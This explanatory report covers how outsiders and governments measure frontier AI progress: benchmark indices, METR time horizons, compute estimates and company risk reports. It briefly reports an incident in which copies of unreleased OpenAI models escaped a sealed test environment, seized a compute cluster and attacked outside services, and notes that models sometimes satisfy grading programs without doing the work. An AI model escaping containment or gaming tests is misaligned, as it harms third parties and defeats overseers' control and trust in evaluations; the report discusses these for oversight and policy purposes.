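# Who measures AI progress, and what AI companies know that governments do not

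## What indicators of AI progress are and who holds them

Indicators of AI progress are measurements of how capable artificial intelligence systems are, how quickly they improve, and what it takes to improve them. Test scores are the best-known kind. Others include the amount of computing a company spends on training, the size of its research staff, the share of its code that AI writes, and the accidents it records. Some of these are public, but the most informative are in the internal records of a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government sees those only if a company agrees to share them or a law requires it to. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party, in this case the company, has information relevant to a decision that the other party, the government, lacks.

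### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A single model can write text, repair software and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers train these models. The model processes enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so even they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

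Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, written as a power of ten, such as 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion). For years, much of the improvement from one model to the next came from more training compute, so it served as a proxy for capability. It is now a less reliable proxy. Since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial round and from extra computing when the model is used.

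A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, gives the example of SWE-bench, in which a model gets real code and a real bug report and is scored on whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is "saturated", meaning that it can no longer be used to tell which of two good models is better.

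Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model in its own work, whether or not the model goes on sale. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the company that builds them. They also expected companies to keep a growing number of these systems internal, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals can't use it. Anthropic's own chart of code output shows this head start, marking both when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released.

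Such a model is most valuable in AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do some of this work instead of people. It ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do everything.

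A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, chiefly because AI does the work of improving AI. AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. As many copies of these systems can do this work as the available computing power can run. Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up plausible, though a shortage of computing power or difficulty putting AI to work could dampen it.

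### Why a government would want early warning

How much warning a government gets depends on what kind of takeoff it faces, and researchers disagree about that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two camps. Gradualists expect continuous, observable improvement, with weaker systems transforming the world well before stronger ones arrive. If they are right, a government can learn most of what it needs by watching products and the economy. The other camp thinks that once AI does a substantial part of AI research, years of progress could happen in months or weeks, inside the laboratories, before the economy shows much sign of it. The dispute is unsettled, but governments have reason to watch the laboratories as long as the second camp has a fair chance of being right.

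*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends that officials be ready to act before any system can automate AI research. If governments cannot see what AI companies are developing, the paper argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

People can want this information without favouring restraint. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, worried about both the direct risks and a political backlash that produces bad policy, such as broad bans on new data centres. Institutions take years to understand a technology, even when AI progress speeds up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk useless or harmful measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they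 wait for proof. Better indicators give policymakers evidence sooner, though they don't remove the dilemma.

IFP acknowledges that full automation might only keep the present trend going, and it noted that public benchmarking by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic had given it access to internal data. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, since they differ in date and method and METR's covers only one company. But an official who relied on the public numbers in August would have concluded that progress had not sped up.

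METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later.

### Five questions for an outside observer

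Anyone trying to follow AI progress from outside has to answer these:

1. How capable are the best models, including those that no company has released?
2. How fast are they improving?
3. How much of the improvement is due to AI?
4. What inputs go in: how much computing, how many staff, how much money?
5. What has gone wrong?

Outsiders can test the capabilities of publicly available models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Even with access, testers are nearing the limits of what they can measure. METR had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take humans "at least" 16 hours, near the most it could measure without new tasks. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its owner gives them access.

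Measuring the speed of AI progress requires repeated measurements on one scale, and companies hold series of such measurements that outsiders don't. One series tracks pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text after its first stage of training (lower is better). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist published OpenAI's. Kaplan says that laboratories rarely share such data. A major limitation of pretraining loss is that it leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

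AI's own contribution to AI progress is the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. It instead offers internal figures, which show that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, but outsiders have no way to work out the correct number.

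Inputs are easier to estimate from outside a company, at least in total. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing at around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI supply at the end of 2025. Investment and share prices are public too, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends watching them because they reflect expectations about the future, though noisily. Outsiders can't easily see how a company divides its inputs. A company may be automating its research if it shifts computing towards running AI systems as researchers, or if its spending on machines grows much faster than its wage bill, but neither change would show up in the totals.

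IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a sealed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In IFP's reading, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

Some indicators move before the change an observer cares about, and others only after it. A test of whether a model can replicate a machine-learning paper is a leading indicator of AI R&D automation, because a model needs that ability before a company can hand research work over to it. Chan and colleagues point out that rising scores show automation getting closer but not how far off it is. Compute efficiency is a lagging indicator. If developers need half as much computing this year to reach last year's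 score, efficiency has doubled, and a large, sustained jump could mean that AI is speeding up the discovery of better methods. This is firmer evidence, but it arrives only after the discoveries are in use. That delay hardly matters in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it makes the indicator useless as a warning.

In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants named coding ability most often as a milestone. Two participants named companies' decisions to keep their models internal for a competitive edge. Outsiders could easily miss that milestone, because all they would see is a lack of news.

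### Who collects what

The collectors differ most in how they can get information. Some use public material, some need a company's consent, and a few can demand it under a law.

| Collector | What it collects | What the access rests on | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark results, which it merges into a single scale; estimates of companies' computing | Public data | Capability of released models, speed, inputs |
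| METR, testing from outside | The length of task that released models can complete; their skill at AI research | Public access to the models | Capability of released models, speed |
| METR, inside Anthropic in 2026 | Internal results for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, surveys, interviews | Consent, with a right for the company to redact | Capability, speed, AI's share, inputs |
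| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Results of their own tests, in some cases before a model's release | Consent | Capability |
| The companies | All of this for their own models, plus the allocation of computing, spending and incident records | Their own records, which they publish by choice except where a law applies | All five |
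| State authorities in California and New York | Companies' safety frameworks; reports of serious incidents | Legal compulsion | Incidents |
| EU AI Office | Safety documents on the most capable models; reports of serious incidents | Legal compulsion, with a voluntary code as one way to comply | Capability, incidents |

Legal compulsion covers the least information. IFP found that US law does not require disclosure of the vast majority of the information relevant to automated AI research. Outsiders can learn much more when a company agrees to give them access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises what METR saw in 11 weeks at Anthropic: performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. But the company also sets the terms of that access. Anthropic redacted a majority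 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and when a House of Commons committee asked for the missing material, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it.

### How the demand for government visibility arose

Early proposals asked for far less. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments to track benchmarks, research publications and AI systems already in use. They warned that the gap between what governments and the private sector know would otherwise widen. They expressly did not seek privileged access to company information, only what an ordinary customer could see. This was sensible when companies published a good deal. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described the architecture, training method and data of its GPT-3 model in detail.

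By 2023 this openness was fading. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's training compute or design, citing competition and safety. That year the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, in which Mulani and Whittlestone outlined a voluntary pilot between leading laboratories and the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Companies would file a "training run report" with the results of their capability tests and details of their computing, ideally at least a month before training began, and update it through to release. A policy manager and two experts could run the scheme.

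Three laboratories had pledged that same week to give the UK government early access to their models, so the paper had to explain why access wasn't enough. Its reasons still hold. A report can include results from tests that the government lacks the skill to run and facts that nobody can learn by using a model, and it can arrive before the model exists. The paper also warned that, under its own plan, a company that must share bad results may stop looking for them.

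The United States briefly went further. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even if the order had stayed in force, its threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which, according to Kaplan, used less computing than that.

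Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that companies report details of training and upcoming models only to governments. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. They note that companies might refuse because they could lose trade secrets, damage their reputations, invite lawsuits, or expose themselves while competitors stay out. A voluntary scheme could address these concerns with anonymised reports and a deposit that companies get back by taking part in good faith. Regulation could add legal protection for those who report and penalties for those who misreport.

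Neither the UK plan nor the 2024 framework included the share of a company's research done by AI among the things to report. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to fill that gap. They thought four were especially suitable for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing across activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing. In September, Anthropic joined the call for such measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledged that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories, and gave a first snapshot of the company's own figures on AI's share of its research, its oversight of AI agents and its allocation of computing.

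## Measuring progress from public evidence

Anyone can run a released model on a set of test questions, time people doing the same work, or add up what companies disclose about their power use and spending. Epoch AI and METR do most of this measurement.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, sometimes months. A benchmark also can't rank two models unless both have been tested on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed both problems by fitting the results of many benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

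They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. They then assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

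C, D and s can't be observed directly, so a program infers them from the scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would stretching the whole scale. They therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

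The paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, s × (C − D) for GPT-4 is 3 × (1.60 − 2.0) = −1.2, and the formula gives a score of 23%. For GPT-5 it is 1.95, which gives 88%. The same formula can turn a score into a capability, so a new model that scores 70% on this benchmark must have a capability of 2.28, which is the paper's figure for OpenAI's o1.

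On a harder benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 3.0, GPT-4 would score about 1% and GPT-5 26%. Researchers can place a later model on the same scale even if it takes only the harder test, because GPT-5's scores on both tests establish the difference in difficulty between them. With enough of these overlaps, researchers can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though no single benchmark suits both.

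On this scale, the best models at release improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's improvement is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published ECI uses a larger scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In a data insight from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 11 November newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was above that trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a few days later.

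Small differences on the index mean little. In an earlier release of the data, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, or about half a year of progress. Scores also change after publication. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the figure in the November newsletter. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's new way of fitting the index, which gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two models directly.

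The assumption that one number can describe a model is false, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They kept it because it was the simplest thing to try. It predicts most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate scores for some fields. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

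### Task length as a measure of ability

A minister can't tell from an ECI of 174 what a model can do. A more intuitive unit is the 50% time horizon, which METR proposed in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed. The model makes six attempts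 at each task, with tools for running code. Reviewers check for cheating, since models sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the work.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much as Epoch does, but with task length in the place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, H is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.7. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.4 and the chance is 20%. On a half-hour task the chance is 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is half an hour. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which matter more to anyone who wants to rely on a model.

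A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because somebody who already knows the project would be quicker.

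### Why the error bars grew

In December 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's David Rein discusses this example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). According to *The Autonomous Frontier*, an online book, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace the interval covers two years of progress, so the measurement could hardly distinguish a model a year ahead of the trend from one on it.

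The next models were even harder to measure. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why its author didn't take that figure literally. METR has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and more of the long ones rely on guesses for how long humans take. Opus 4.6 had also nearly saturated the test. METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time to find the 50% point. If the model passes almost everything, the data only show that the point is at some longer task length, and the upper end of the interval rises sharply. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May, reached 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR's measurements are unreliable.

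In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. But even routine choices in the analysis now matter for estimates near the top of the range. A METR note from March 2026 reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' much less.

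Because METR publishes its code and raw data, outsiders have tested how fragile its numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But it could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested without data that METR hasn't released.

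I trust the trend in time horizons much more than any single estimate, and there may be no estimate worth quoting for the newest models.

### Estimating computing from power and spending

Companies keep most facts about their computing secret, but there is public evidence of the electricity, buildings and money it requires. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation uses this evidence. Its estimate for OpenAI starts with the company's disclosure that its computing drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this power into chips using the amount each type of Nvidia chip draws in a server, and assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. It then expresses the total in a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's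 computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Some of that uncertainty comes from not knowing whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment or the cooling as well. Epoch gives the second reading a 10% chance. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the rental price of chips, which gave 1.64 million. This nearly matches the estimate based on gigawatts, and such agreement between methods with different inputs is about as good as outside evidence gets. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

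Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. Epoch's main figure for the company's power, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and a company has reasons to slant its account of a rival. Epoch widened the range to between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic also rents three kinds of chip, so Epoch had to guess the share of Amazon's Trainium2, partly from the size of an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. But raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100 equivalents. A bigger problem is that Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 but had about 75% as much power. Epoch lists several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but cannot choose between them.

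The growth of AI companies' spending and computing capacity is easier to see than the absolute level. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

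### From a company's chips to a single model

A company's total computing capacity is weak evidence of how much compute it uses to train the models it releases. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to other work, such as experiments.

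Outsiders have two standard ways to estimate how much computation went into training a single model. If the developer publishes the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of word-pieces of text it learned from, they multiply the two and then multiply by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece. Frontier developers rarely publish either figure now. The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the fraction of that speed they reached. For example, 25,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40% of top speed. If the developer actually used twice as many chips and did the arithmetic at half the precision, which doubles these chips' speed, that estimate would be too low by a factor of four.

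Such estimates are rarely tested, but in December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data.

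Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his figures within a day in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed, partly from the price of using the models, which depends on their size, that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thought Anthropic might have used half as many chips and the slower, more precise arithmetic, which are the two errors in the example above. He also pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations.

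In March 2025 the writer Ethan Mollick had already corrected an article, in a note the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, to say that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Outsiders tend to assume that a better model took more computing. Kaplan says their estimates are off because better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than additional computing has. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations this year takes fewer than 2 × 10^25 next year, so someone whose knowledge of methods is a year out of date will guess far too high.

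The disclosure doesn't contradict Epoch's estimates of total capacity, since a company can own many chips and use few of them for any one run. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports his prediction that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. If he is right, public estimates of training compute will become less useful each year for judging how capable a model is, which is a problem for laws that use 10^26 operations as a threshold.

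### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public attempt to answer the question in its title. It looked at four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

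Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which produce many intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate.

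WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch may have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct ones. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

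In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 for the ECI, whose growth rate rose by 90%, and to October 2024 for METR's horizon, whose growth rate rose by 40%. The speed-up was about two years old by August 2026, which helps explain why Epoch's public data showed no recent one then.

But an industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the public scores by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the whole industry seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this reading, the doubling METR found in Anthropic's progress may reflect the same change in training methods reaching Anthropic a year later, with less of it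 due to AI doing research. METR, which saw internal evidence that it could not publish, attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Public scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same acceleration.

Public data can also miss a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, using their scores on the company's internal version of the ECI. He and nostalgebraist disagree about how much the public data show, and both readings are possible because there are so few releases per company.

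### Are these the right things to measure?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people circulating the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the chart doesn't show this. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't grade. In METR's follow-up work, models did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

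The ECI has the same weakness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

METR replies that when it measured horizons in other fields, they started at different lengths but showed similar exponential growth. That is a reasonable defence of the chart as a measure of how fast AI is improving. But the chart is little help in predicting when a model will be able to run a research project, because that depends on how long the horizon is in research.

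A deeper objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the thermometer. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't measure how much better, so an apparent acceleration in AI may be a product of the scale. For example, Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon rises exponentially with its capability score. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale therefore corresponds to a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold each year.

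Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's measure is uneven too. He refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. He recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons.

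A partial answer to Lewis is that smoothly stretching a scale can create or remove a gradual acceleration but can't remove a sudden one. If the pace of progress doubles on a particular date, the pace just after that date is still twice the pace just before it on any smooth rescaling. A sharp break like the one in Epoch's pair of lines is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gentle upward curve, but Epoch's data don't clearly distinguish between the two.

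Different measures can also show different rates of progress for the same models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of the models' capabilities showed no comparable acceleration, and researchers don't yet agree on why.

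### Who pays the measurers

Epoch AI and METR are nonprofits that depend mainly on philanthropy. In 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which channels donations to nonprofits. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. Epoch takes industry money for some projects. Google DeepMind paid for Ho and colleagues' work on the method behind the ECI, and two of the five authors work there. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch built and includes in the index, and Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open about this.

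None of this shows that the numbers are slanted, and the best safeguard is that outsiders can check much of the work. Ho and colleagues published their code, and Fithian and ErnestScribbler could dispute METR's results only because METR had shared the data. A more practical limitation is that METR, by its own account, can't evaluate every notable model. By May 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

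### Questions that public data cannot answer

Public measurements rank released models fairly well and show roughly how fast they are improving. They don't include an internal model until its release, by which time it may have been affecting research for months. Outsiders can estimate a company's chips and spending to within perhaps a third, but not how the company allocates them.

AI's own contribution to AI progress mostly can't be measured from public evidence, but METR has found a way to measure part of it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment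 needed no company's permission and could be repeated with each new model. Because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. It also covers only one task, and a company's overall progress depends on many others, including some limited by computing rather than human work.

No method of public measurement detects what has gone wrong inside a company. Outsiders learn of an incident if the company reports it, if someone leaks it, or if it affects a third party, as happened when the escaped OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.

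## Reading what AI companies report about themselves

When an AI company keeps a model for its own use, the public learns about it mostly from what the company chooses to write. A system card, published with a new model, describes the company's tests of it. A risk report is a periodic argument about how dangerous the company's models are, including those it hasn't released. Some companies also publish posts on how much of their research is now done by AI. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business, finances and risks.

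| Document | What the company puts in it | Who checks it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests of one model's abilities and safeguards | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers it invites | Most of what happens inside the company between releases |
| Risk report | An argument about catastrophic risk from all its models | Outside reviewers, if the company agrees | Commercially sensitive evidence; anything after the cut-off date |
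| Post on research automation | Figures on code, staff productivity and AI's share of the work | Nobody has to | The raw data, and often the method |
| Securities filing | Finances, spending and risks to investors | Auditors check the annual accounts; investors can sue over false statements | The evidence behind technical claims |

### What a company leaves out, and what it doesn't know

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its system cards cover only some dimensions of risk, mainly what a model can do. The company planned to publish the broader risk reports every three to six months. The next one, from August, ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't test such a model, so even a short description of it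 is useful.

Anthropic's August report came out on the 14th and covered the period up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that this month-long delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. He also found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats. The company thought they weren't catastrophic enough to include.

A company can also leave something out because it hasn't noticed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the exchanges took place over eleven months. When Anthropic found the gap, it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. No outside reader of the February report could have caught the gap, and a reviewer who relied on the company's account of its safeguards would have missed it too.

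Other omissions are deliberate. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it removed text that would help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR and an internal review team saw everything the company removed and commented on whether the removals were appropriate. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But these reviews happen by agreement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't done so for the August report.

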